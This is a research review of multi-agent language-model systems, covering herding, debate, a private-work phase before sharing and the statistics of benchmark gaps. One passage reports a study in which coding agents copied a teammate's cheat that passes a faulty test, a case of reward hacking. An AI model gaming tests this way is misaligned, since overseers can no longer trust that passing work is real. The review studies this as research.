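Stronger models herded less. Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on a general test of ability showed less divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and a less certain −0.55 under weak influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve, but warn that harder tasks and direct communication could increase it.

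The experiment only partly applies to research agents, because no song is the right answer and its agents saw counts instead of evidence. An agent choosing among 48 titles has little other information, so following the counts may be sensible. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the divergence and the differences between worlds shrank. A solver in its first rounds also has many possible leads and little evidence of its own, so it may be especially easy to steer then.

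### Debate among ten copies of one model

Herding can also lower accuracy on questions with right answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a model answered difficult mathematics and science questions over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning before revising its own answer. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended with a vote.

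Debate scored below self-correction for all three small models tested, on both sets of questions. The gaps ranged from 1.7 to 27.6 percentage points, although the two for Llama 3.1 8B were small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

This helps explain the gains from debate that Du and colleagues found, since their comparison did not show how much came from extra computation. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 25.6 percent of the time with a single answer, 58.8 percent with debate and 61.0 percent with self-correction, so most of the improvement did not require the agents to read one another's work. In five of the six combinations, agents did better when they read reasoning about unrelated problems than when they debated.

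Debate made the Qwen agents agree more but did not make them more accurate. On the science questions, an average of 90 percent of them agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 82 percent after self-correction, but the team's accuracy was lower after debate, at 60.7 percent compared with 66.7 percent. Agents conformed almost as much when they read two others as when they read nine. On the mathematics questions, they adopted the previous round's most common answer 69 percent of the time when they read two others and 73 percent when they read nine.

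Ministral 3 8B failed differently. On the mathematics questions, its agents abandoned a correct answer 70 percent of the time after reading the others' work, but they agreed with one another less than they did under self-correction. The extra text seems to have disrupted their reasoning rather than led them to agree. At least one agent had the right answer on 53 percent of these questions, but the team answered only 21 percent correctly. Some of that gap would occur in any vote, because a right answer held by one agent in ten usually loses.

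All three models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models, and the agents had no tools. A more capable research agent might check a claim that these agents accepted. Still, the study shows that when debate improves on a single answer, the improvement may come from having a second attempt rather than from the debate itself.

### Reading complete solutions

Agents that read a teammate's full work can copy its method as well as its answer, even when their instructions forbid that method. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which only cheating code could pass. When the team's shared record contained only honest work, 4 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. After an AI reviewer had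 rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one still cheated. When an honest teammate gave a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had accepted it. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so comparing the agents' text might not reveal that they had converged on one method.

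In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied how agents converge on permitted methods. They used 11 optimization tasks whose solutions a program could score, such as finding a short route through 50 cities. Every arrangement of agents had the same token and time limits. Some teams used a single model, and others mixed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To isolate the effect of interaction, Ann and colleagues subtracted the agents' score when working separately from their score when interacting. Scores run from 0 for a trivial solution to 1 for the best known one. The table gives the average difference over eight tasks.

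| Arrangement | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One agent solves, one criticizes, one revises | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Two agents debate, then a model merges their solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Three agents work separately, then a model combines their solutions | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Interaction slightly helped teams whose agents all used the same model but hurt mixed teams, except when the agents finished their proposals before anyone read them. Ann and colleagues argue that mixed teams begin with more varied solutions and lose that variety when the agents read one another's work. Mixed teams also had a harder baseline to beat, because separate attempts by three different models cover more possibilities than separate attempts by one. On average, none of the arrangements beat the best single-agent method.

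Ann and colleagues conclude that agents converge within one round of reading full solutions, and the scores by round are compatible with this. In the mixed debates, agents exchanged only criticisms in round 2 and first read full solutions in round 3. On one task, where lower scores are better, the average fell from 889 to 72 and then rose to 274. The reversal was smaller on a second task, while scores in debates within one model improved every round on both tasks. But the debates ended with a model merging the two solutions, so a poor merge could also explain the reversals.

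The direct evidence that solutions became more alike is weaker. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 when a model combined the separate proposals in the last row of the table. For debate, the distance was 0.312, almost the same as for the separate proposals before they were combined. The measured benefit of mixing models also depends heavily on one task, for which GPT-4o produced the same simple, high-scoring solution every time. Mixing models raised the average score by 0.188 with this task included, but by only 0.014 without it.

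The effect of criticism depended on the task. In the knapsack problem, agents had to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Debates that mixed models produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for debates within one model. In another task, agents had to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced. The mixed debates never produced a valid solution to this task, while those within one model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs.

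Ann and colleagues suggest that criticism helps when an agent can easily find the broken rule, as with an overweight knapsack, but another of their results fits this poorly. When Gemini worked with a Gemini critic, the share of valid solutions rose from 0 to 47 percent on the knapsack problem but rose more, from 0 to 73 percent, on the problem with evenly spaced numbers, where the fault is supposedly harder to find. On two tasks without such strict rules, the first round of criticism made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs.

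Separate proposals did well partly because a program had scored each one. On five of the seven tasks that Ann and colleagues examined, the combining model copied the best proposal at least 80 percent of the time. Solvers working on a research question rarely have such a score, so they usually need to see some of one another's evidence to recognize which of them has found the right answer.

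## Working in private first: the Mutual-Evolve procedure and its tests

In Mutual-Evolve, several solvers work on a question alone for a fixed number of rounds before sharing their findings. Wu and colleagues published the procedure in May 2026 as part of their BioMedArena toolkit. They ran it with private phases of different lengths, including none, so their results are direct evidence on whether delaying the exchange helps.

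### How the procedure works

Every run starts with an empty workspace and four solvers that use the same model and tools. The solvers differ only in temperature. If the temperatures are evenly spaced, they would be about 0.1, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.9.

This spread may make some solvers better than others, not just different. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. One model solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4 percent at 0. Another solved about 64 percent at both 0.2 and 0.

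For the first ten rounds (T = 10), a solver can neither read the workspace nor write to it. At the end of each round, it waits until the others have finished theirs. This barrier prevents a fast solver from posting while a slow one is still working in private, but it also makes each round last as long as the slowest solver takes.

Posting becomes possible in round 11. The model decides whether to post anything, and it labels each entry with one of four "banks":

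- The **error bank** holds failed lines of reasoning and hypotheses that a solver has ruled out.
- The **skill bank** holds strategies and rules of thumb that other solvers could reuse.
- The **tool bank** holds notable tool calls and their results.
- The **guide bank** holds facts, constraints and key pieces of evidence.

The banks sort entries by kind, not by reliability. Solver A's overly broad claim about statins and CYP3A4 would go into the guide bank beside C's page on fluvastatin. Each entry is labeled with its origin, but nobody checks the entry before the other solvers read it.

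Solvers read the workspace every third round (K = 3). The workspace is still empty at the start of round 11, so the first read that can return anything comes at the start of round 14, followed by reads in rounds 17 and 20. In general, the first useful read is in round T + K + 1. (Wu and colleagues count rounds from 0, so their numbers are one lower.) Each read returns everything in all four banks.

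A solver must also use tools in at least ten rounds before it can finish. If it gives an answer sooner, the program prompts it to keep investigating. The earliest it can finish is therefore round 11, when sharing opens. A solver that finishes then can post findings with its answer, but it won't have read anything from the others.

After all the solvers stop, each one that reached an answer reads the entire workspace, without access to tools, and confirms or changes its answer. The program then counts these answers as votes, giving more weight to solvers that posted more entries.

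The votes are not independent because of this final confirmation, however long the private phase lasts. A solver may also see a false claim for the first time at this step, when it can no longer look anything up and can only check the claim against evidence already in its record.

### The fluvastatin question, round by round

Here is one way that the four solvers from the earlier example might handle the fluvastatin question under these rules.

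| Round | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | The solvers work alone. A and B come to favor CYP3A4. C finds a page showing that CYP2C9 breaks down most fluvastatin. D rules out an inherited muscle disease. |
| 11 | Sharing opens. A answers CYP3A4, posts its claim about statins to the guide bank, and stops. C posts its page to the guide bank, and D posts the ruled-out disease to the error bank. |
| 12–13 | B, C and D continue. C confirms that fluconazole blocks CYP2C9 and posts that too. |
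| 14 | B, C and D read all four entries. B sees that it has been reading about the wrong statin and looks up fluvastatin. |
| 15–16 | C answers CYP2C9 and stops, and then B does the same. |
| 17 | D, the only solver still working, reads the workspace again and answers CYP2C9. |
| Final confirmation | All four read the whole workspace. A sees C's evidence for the first time and has to weigh it against its own review without any further searching. |
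| Vote | CYP2C9 wins by at least three solvers to one. |

C had already opened its page on fluvastatin when it read A's claim, so it could judge the claim against that page. Without a private phase, C would have read the claim in round 4, perhaps before opening the page.

The run could have gone worse if B and D had also answered CYP3A4 in round 11, because no solver would have been left to check C's evidence with tools. C's answer could then have won only if C's posts had persuaded the others to change their minds during final confirmation.

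### Results for different private phases

Wu and colleagues ran an ablation on Mutual-Evolve, changing or removing one part at a time and measuring the effect. All these runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table's last column converts the percentages into numbers of questions and adds the two sets together.

| Version | HLE-Gold (149 questions) | BixBench (205 questions) | Right answers out of 354 |
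|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 32.2% | 34.1% | 118 |
| Self-consistency | 35.6% | 35.6% | 126 |
| Mutual-Evolve, no private phase | 32.9% | 32.2% | 115 |
| Mutual-Evolve, T = 5 | 37.6% | 36.1% | 130 |
| Mutual-Evolve, T = 10 | 41.6% | 42.4% | 149 |
| Mutual-Evolve, T = 15 | 39.6% | 37.6% | 136 |

Four solvers that shared findings from the start got about as many questions right as one agent working alone. When they worked in private for ten rounds before sharing, they got 34 more right. On both question sets, accuracy rose as the number of private rounds, T, increased to 10, and then fell.

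Neither set measures research ability perfectly. HLE-Gold comes from Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions on many subjects. FutureHouse, which builds research agents, found that about 29 percent of the exam's biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set, which Wu and colleagues probably used. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and found an 18 percent error rate, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

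BixBench has a similar problem. Its questions come from separate data analyses, each with its own rules, such as which samples to leave out. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which audited the set, warns that some official answers depend on choices not stated in the question, so a sound analysis can be marked wrong.

Wu and colleagues also used a multiple-choice version of BixBench, in which lucky guesses earn points. *CoRefine* (2026) calculates that guessing on 205 questions with five options would usually score between 14.6 and 25.4 percent. Sonnet 4.5 scored 17.1 percent without the toolkit, so it may have done little better than guessing. These flaws affect every version of Mutual-Evolve, so they are more likely to obscure differences between versions than to create them.

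Wu and colleagues report larger gains in their main results, but those gains come from the full toolkit. With it, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20.8 to 41.6 percent on HLE-Gold and from 17.1 to 42.4 percent on BixBench. A single agent achieved more than half of each gain. All 12 models tested with the full toolkit improved on HLE-Gold, but Wu and colleagues varied the private phase only with Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models herded less in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, so a private phase may matter less for models more capable than Sonnet 4.5.

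### Changing the other settings

The ablation also varied how often solvers read the workspace, how many solvers there were, and whether they confirmed their answers at the end. Each row below differs from the default version in one respect.

| Version | HLE-Gold | BixBench | Right answers out of 354 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (N = 4, T = 10, K = 3) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 149 |
| Reading every round (K = 1) | 38.3% | 38.0% | 135 |
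| Reading every fifth round (K = 5) | 40.3% | 35.1% | 132 |
| Two solvers (N = 2) | 38.9% | 38.5% | 137 |
| Eight solvers (N = 8) | 36.9% | 40.5% | 138 |
| No final confirmation | 37.6% | 38.5% | 135 |

Reading more often and reading less often both lowered the score. Reading every round (K = 1) may have hurt because a mistaken post reaches the other solvers one round later, before its author has had time to correct it. With K = 5, the reason may be that the first useful read comes in round 16, when some solvers may already have stopped.

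Going from four solvers to eight did not help, even though a group of eight probably contains the right answer more often. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one of their coding agents solved 34.4 percent of tasks in a single attempt, while at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9 percent. However, a larger group also produces more posts to read and more chances for one to be wrong.

Final confirmation seemed to add 14 right answers, but some of that gain could come from the chance to reconsider rather than from the other solvers' findings. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) controls for this by having an agent answer the same question again without seeing anyone else's response. The ablation has no such control, which matters because in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debate experiments, agents that reviewed only their own work did better than agents that read one another's.

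Wu and colleagues also tried different ways to keep each solver's record manageable. In the default version, a solver keeps working notes, and the program summarizes older parts of the record when it gets too long. Adding any one of four other methods, such as deleting old tool results, lowered the total to between 131 and 145. A more expensive version, Heavy Mutual-Evolve, reached 156, but Wu and colleagues chose the lighter one as the default to balance accuracy against cost.

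### How much the numbers can support

Each percentage comes from a limited number of questions, so luck can make one version look better than another. The standard error estimates how far a gap would typically move by chance. If two versions answer fractions p₁ and p₂ of n questions correctly, a simple estimate for the gap between them is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

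For T = 10 and no private phase, p₁ is 0.421, p₂ is 0.325 and n is 354. The standard error is 0.036, or about 13 questions. The gap of 34 questions is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time.

Both versions answered the same questions, but this estimate treats them as if they had answered different ones. Comparing them question by question would be more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this approach, called a paired comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that pairing typically divides the standard error by about 1.4. The last column of the next table assumes the same reduction here.

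| Comparison | Gap in questions | Standard errors, unpaired | Standard errors, if pairing helps as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 over no private phase | 34 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| T = 10 over self-consistency | 23 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| T = 10 over T = 5 | 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| T = 10 over T = 15 | 13 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Self-consistency over no private phase | 11 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Researchers often treat a gap of about two standard errors as the minimum for taking an effect seriously. By that standard, the evidence that this system needs a private phase is fairly good. The evidence is weak that ten rounds are better than 15, or that sharing from the start is worse than not sharing at all. *Learning to Share* (2026) gives the last claim some outside support, as it found that adding every intermediate step to a shared memory saved time but lowered accuracy. The changes to K, N and final confirmation each lowered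 the number of correct answers by between 11 and 17, or about one standard error, so these drops may be due to chance rather than the reasons suggested above.

The real paired figures depend on how often two versions disagree. Suppose that only the T = 10 version is right on u questions, and only the version without a private phase is right on v. The gap is u − v, and if there is no real difference, its standard error is about √(u + v). A gap of 34 would be 4.3 standard errors if u = 49 and v = 15, but only 2.7 if u = 94 and v = 60. Wu and colleagues have released records of individual runs, so other researchers could calculate the true value if those records cover the ablation.

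The result could be weaker than it appears because several BixBench questions may come from the same data analysis, and a solver that misunderstands the data may get all of them wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that corrects for this by adding the covariance between questions in the same group. If BixBench questions came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the unpaired estimate for the benefit of a private phase would fall from 2.7 to about 2.2 standard errors.

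Repeating a run can also change its score. Bjarnason and colleagues compared identical runs of a coding agent on the same tasks and found that the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation sometimes above 1.5 points. Similar variation here would typically shift the gap between two runs by about nine questions. A vote among four solvers may be steadier than a single agent, but the 13-question gap between T = 10 and T = 15 could still easily shrink or disappear in a second run.

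Wu and colleagues tested 13 variants of the default version, including those with other ways of voting or managing the record, and all 13 scored lower on both question sets. The default settings may be the best, or the default version may have had a lucky run. Every comparison uses that same run, so if it was lucky, all the variants look worse than they are.

Twelve of the 13 variants kept a private phase, and they got between 130 and 145 questions right, with an average of 136. The one without a private phase got 115, which is 15 fewer than the worst of the others. This gap makes it less likely that the benefit comes only from a lucky default run. Compared with the average of the twelve, the benefit is 21 questions, or about 6 percentage points, rather than the 34 questions, or nearly 10 points, found with the default run. The true benefit at the default settings may lie between the two,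 since some of the variants are probably worse than the default.

### What else changes when the private phase gets longer

A longer private phase delays sharing and changes how much of it can happen. The next table covers a solver that stops at the first opportunity, in round 11.

| Private rounds (T) | First round for posting | First useful read | Useful reads before this solver stops | Rounds in which it can post |
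|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 16 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 10, this solver reads nothing from the others while it can still search. If most solvers stop that early, the default version is close to self-consistency with one exchange of evidence at the end, similar to how Ann and colleagues had agents finish separate proposals before a model combined them. If most solvers continue for another ten rounds, they read the workspace several times, and the result is better evidence about sharing during the search. The accuracy scores do not show how long most solvers continued.

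At T = 15, a solver can finish before sharing opens, so its evidence never reaches the others. If all four finish by round 15, the workspace stays empty, and each solver's final confirmation only rechecks its own answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that too long a private phase wastes effort on isolated work, but the lower score at T = 15, if real, could instead come from solvers that finished without posting anything.

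The version with no private phase differs in other ways too. Its solvers have ten more rounds to post in, so one that posts often can gain a much larger share of the weighted vote. They also receive the workspace earlier and more often, which adds text to their records. That text could distract them even if it is true, and could cause the program to summarize their own evidence sooner.

The ablation results also list accuracy but not the number of tokens or model calls, so it is unclear whether the versions use the same amount of compute. Versions of Mutual-Evolve with different private phases may use similar amounts, since they all have four solvers and the same ten-round minimum. Mutual-Evolve may use more than self-consistency, because it adds a final call for each solver and forces solvers to keep investigating when they try to stop early. Some of its 23-question advantage could come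 from this extra work. The toolkit's logs record the tokens and cost of every call, so it should be possible to measure the difference.

### Separating bad findings from lost diversity

Wu and colleagues offer two reasons for a private phase. Early findings may be poor and mislead other solvers, which they say is "possibly" why shorter private phases did worse. Solvers also need time to develop different lines of search. Wu and colleagues do not report grading workspace entries for correctness or measuring how much the solvers' searches differed, so the results cannot show which reason matters more.

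The answer would affect how people design these systems. If wrong findings cause the harm, agents could share findings from the first round as long as something filtered out the errors. If lost diversity causes it, agents should delay sharing even true findings.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of a coding agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small differences grow into different strategies. Solvers may therefore start to differ well before round 10. But two solvers can use different words while following the same lead, and they may need several more rounds to gather different evidence.

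An experiment could separate the two explanations by controlling what solvers read during the first ten rounds. The researchers would first run many groups without a private phase and save everything those groups posted in rounds 1 to 10. Experts would then grade each saved entry as right or wrong.

New groups would work on the same questions. In rounds 1 to 10, their solvers would post nothing but would read saved entries every third round. From round 11, the program would stop showing the saved entries, and the new solvers would start sharing with one another in an empty workspace. The groups would differ only in what they had read before then:

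- One set of groups would read nothing, as in an ordinary private phase.
- In another, all four solvers would read entries saved from the same earlier group.
- In a third, each solver would read entries from a different earlier group.
- Two more sets would repeat the last two conditions with the wrong entries removed.

The researchers would record each solver's answer before final confirmation as well as the result of the vote. If wrong findings cause the harm, individual solvers should become less accurate, whether they read the same entries or different ones, and removing the wrong entries should restore their accuracy. If lost diversity causes it, individual accuracy should fall less, but solvers that read the same entries should more often make the same mistakes. Giving each solver different entries should then improve the vote, and removing the wrong entries should make less difference.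 Both effects could also be present.

Individual answers matter here because having solvers read different entries could improve the vote under either explanation. Four solvers that read four different mistakes may give four different wrong answers, which are easier to outvote than one wrong answer shared by all four.

Removing wrong entries also leaves less text to read, which could itself help. To control for this, the researchers could remove an equal number of randomly chosen entries in another set of groups. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) ran a related check, using an answer key to remove invalid notes from those stored for models. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 530 questions from 60.0 to 77.5 percent. The remaining notes also had a new layout, but changing the layout without removing any notes raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the improvement came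 from the removal.

Solvers might also respond to who appears to have written an entry, or to how many others seem to agree. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) describes how to control for this by keeping the information the same and changing only the signals about its source. In this experiment, some solvers could read the saved entries without the notes on their origin.

The experiment would need more data than the ablation. With 354 questions and one run per version, even a paired comparison would usually miss a real difference smaller than about 5 percentage points. Repeated runs would help. For a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that pairing reduces the standard error from about 6 points to 4, and that also averaging over many runs reduces it to 1 or 2. Giving every solver an equal vote and setting the same token limit for all groups would also help.

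Grading the entries would take the most work. Li and colleagues logged every time an agent wrote to or read from the shared store, graded each entry as true or false, and counted how often an agent read the store while it held a false claim. They also ran a version in which agents could not read the store. But their scenarios were fictional, so they knew in advance which claims were true. For questions like those in HLE-Gold, the answer key gives only the final answer, so experts would have to judge each intermediate finding.

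A smaller study could use the existing run records, if they include the version without a private phase. Experts could grade a sample of posts from that version's early and late rounds without knowing which were which. If the early posts were wrong no more often than the late ones, poor early findings would be unlikely to explain the low score, and the case for lost diversity would be stronger.

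## When to start sharing: search models and studies of human groups

A private phase gives solvers time to check their evidence and keeps their searches different, but it also leads to repeated work and leaves stuck solvers without help. Ten private rounds gave the best score in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Researchers had studied the same trade-off long before, in simulations and in groups of people.

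### A small model of the trade-off

The following model uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. A run lasts R rounds, and the solvers begin to read one another's findings after T private rounds. Let q(T) be the chance that a solver's first finding is right. Reading a right finding raises the reader's chance of a correct final answer by up to g, and reading a wrong one lowers it by up to h. Both effects shrink in proportion to the rounds left, because a reader with less time can do less with what it reads. Compared with never sharing, accuracy then changes by

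$$G(T) = \left(1-\frac{T}{R}\right)\bigl[g\,q(T) - h\,(1-q(T))\bigr]$$

Suppose that R is 20, g and h are both 30 percentage points, and q(T) = 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8ᵀ. A first finding is then right 40 percent of the time if the solver posts it at once, and this figure rises toward 90 percent the longer the solver waits before posting.

| Private rounds (T) | First finding is right | Share of the run left | Change in accuracy, in points |
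|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | −6.0 |
| 2 | 58% | 90% | +4.3 |
| 5 | 74% | 75% | +10.6 |
| 7 | 80% | 65% | +11.5 |
| 10 | 85% | 50% | +10.4 |
| 15 | 88% | 25% | +5.7 |
| 20 | 89% | 0% | 0 |

Sharing immediately does harm because most of the findings are wrong, and sharing at the end has no effect because no time is left to use them. Each extra private round improves the findings by less than the one before but uses up another twentieth of the run, so the benefit peaks at T = 7. Any T from 5 to 10 comes within about one point of the best result, a difference too small for a test with a few hundred questions to detect.

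The best T depends on the assumptions. If a wrong finding does twice as much harm, the best T rises from 7 to 9. If the run is twice as long, it rises from 7 to only 10, so a longer run does not need a proportionally longer private phase. If first findings are already 90 percent right in round 1, waiting gains nothing and the best T is 0. The model leaves out diversity, which would favor waiting longer, and the effort spent on repeated searches, which would favor sharing sooner.

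### Simulated groups that communicate slowly

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated 100 problem solvers. Each held a solution made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on several of the others. Researchers call such problems rugged because they have many solutions that no single change can improve, even though much better ones exist. In every round, each solver copied its best neighbor if that neighbor was doing better. Otherwise it tried one change to its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

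When all the solvers could see one another's solutions, the group improved quickly and then stopped, because everyone had copied the same fairly good solution. When the solvers stood in a line and saw only their neighbors' solutions, good solutions spread slowly, so the others had time to improve different ones. The group in a line did worse early on but better in the end. When groups had an intermediate amount of time, moderately connected ones did best, so the right amount of contact depended on the deadline.

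*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found a similar pattern in a model closer to research. Scientists choose between an established treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment currently looks better and shares the results with their neighbors in a network. If every scientist sees every result, a few unlucky early results can persuade the whole community to drop the new treatment, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would reveal the mistake. In a sparse network, those results reach fewer scientists, and some keep testing the new treatment. Sparse communities settled on the better treatment more often, though they took longer.

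This result depends heavily on the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a wider range of settings and found a clear benefit from sparse communication only when the problem was hard, with two nearly equal treatments, few scientists and little data in each round. In easier cases, densely connected communities were about as accurate as sparse ones and reached their conclusion sooner.

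Zollman added in 2010 that scientists with strong initial opinions also keep a community diverse, because they go on testing treatments that others have given up. But strong opinions combined with sparse communication can keep a community divided for too long.

Language models may have such strong opinions. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice much like the one Zollman's scientists face. An agent had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. It saw both peers' records before every choice. In 30 runs of 50 rounds each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and stay with it.

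If solvers treat leads the same way, a private phase would keep the group diverse, since different solvers would commit to different leads. It might also make them unlikely to switch leads once sharing begins. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may explore more.

### Slow and fast networks of people

Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 data scientists for eight trials. In each trial, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting solutions, choosing which variables to include in a statistical model. In each of 15 rounds, participants could either test a change to their own model or copy someone else's. Everyone in one group saw the four best solutions in the whole group, while each participant in the other saw the solutions of the same four neighbors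 throughout. Both groups therefore had the same amount to read, but good solutions spread more slowly in the second.

After the first round, the average solution was 69 percent better in the fast groups than in the slow groups. By the end, the slow groups were ahead in all eight trials, both on average and in their best solution. If the network made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 128 chance of the same kind of group winning all eight. Only the slow groups found the best possible solution, which they did in four trials.

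People in both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but those in the slow groups explored from more varied starting points. This supports the idea that isolation helps by preserving diversity rather than by making each person work harder. However, the slow groups could still copy from the first round onward, so the experiment is evidence for slower sharing and only indirectly for a private phase.

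The rules also favored the slow groups. Whenever a change made a participant's model worse, the program restored the earlier version, so nobody could pass through a worse solution to reach a better one. This left a group that had converged on one solution with little chance of moving away from it.

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) instead found, in 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people, that fast networks beat slow ones, even on a problem whose features researchers expected to favor slow ones. Sharing also beat working alone. Brackbill and Centola think earlier results conflict because some experiments departed from the assumptions of Lazer and Friedman's model, such as the rule that people accept only improvements.

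How group members copy one another may also matter. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of a 2016 simulation study, reports that fast networks do better when members follow the most common solution, and slower ones do better when members copy the best performer. Solvers reading a workspace usually cannot see which finding is best, but they can see which claims appear several times. They may therefore be closer to members who follow the most common solution, which would favor early sharing. However, the simulated members adopted a common solution only if it scored higher than their own, and a solver that reads "CYP3A4" in three posts has no score to compare.

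*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds the possibility that people build solutions together, using their different skills. In its simulations, groups that mostly copied did better in networks that spread information slowly, while groups that mostly collaborated did better when everyone was connected. Fully connected groups could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. This supports delaying when solvers adopt one another's answers, but not delaying all contact.

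An experiment with networks of 16 people had broadly similar results. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) found in *Facts and Figuring* that tightly clustered networks led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. If agents behave the same way, posting a page about fluvastatin in round 3 could widen the group's search, while posting a conclusion about the enzyme could narrow it.

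### Contact at intervals

Mutual-Evolve also controls how often solvers read the workspace after sharing begins. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested the effect of sharing frequency on people. Groups of three had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each to look for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Some people saw the others' latest routes in every round, some in every third round, and some never. In a second set of trials, participants could also reload their own best earlier route with one click.

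| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Found the shortest route when people could reload their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with contact every third round found the shortest route significantly more often than groups with constant contact, after adjustments for the map and the participants' ability. They also found it more often than groups without contact, but that difference could be due to chance. Their average route was better than that of groups without contact and about as good as that of groups with constant contact, so their members seem to have gained from one another without giving up much exploration.

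Routes improved most in the rounds when people saw one another's work after a break. Even the person with the best route improved most in those rounds, with no better route to copy but the chance to borrow a good stretch from a worse one. People in constant contact were more often within a few changes of the shortest route, but they improved from there in only 2.9 percent of rounds, compared with 8.9 percent for people who had contact every third round.

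The groups with intermittent contact saw one another's routes in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. In the Mutual-Evolve ablation, solvers that read every third round and have no private phase get their first useful reads in the same rounds, but that version scored lowest. A schedule that worked well for people was therefore not enough for the agents.

One likely reason is that people saw the exact length of every route, so they could not mistake a bad one for a good one. Another is the option to reload a route, which reduced exploration and removed the advantage of intermittent contact. A research agent sees the record of its earlier work in every round, so it may behave more like the people who could reload a route than like those who had to start again.

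### Group estimates and false agreement

People who see one another's answers can come to agree without the group becoming more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Participants gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing.

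For n estimates xᵢ with average x̄, and a true value θ, the group's error obeys an exact rule:

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the group's average. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second measures their diversity. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 60, 90, 120 and 150. Their average is 105, so the group's squared error is 25, which equals 1,150 − 1,125. After they see one another's guesses, they change them to 101, 103, 107 and 109. The average is still 105 and the squared error still 25, which now equals 35 − 10. Each guess is closer to the true value, but the group's average is no more accurate, and all four guesses are now too high.

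Lorenz and colleagues found much the same thing, using logarithms of the estimates because a few were extremely high. Seeing others' estimates greatly reduced diversity but did not significantly reduce the group's error. Participants also became more confident. Despite the paper's title, the group's answer did not get worse, but anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted it too much.

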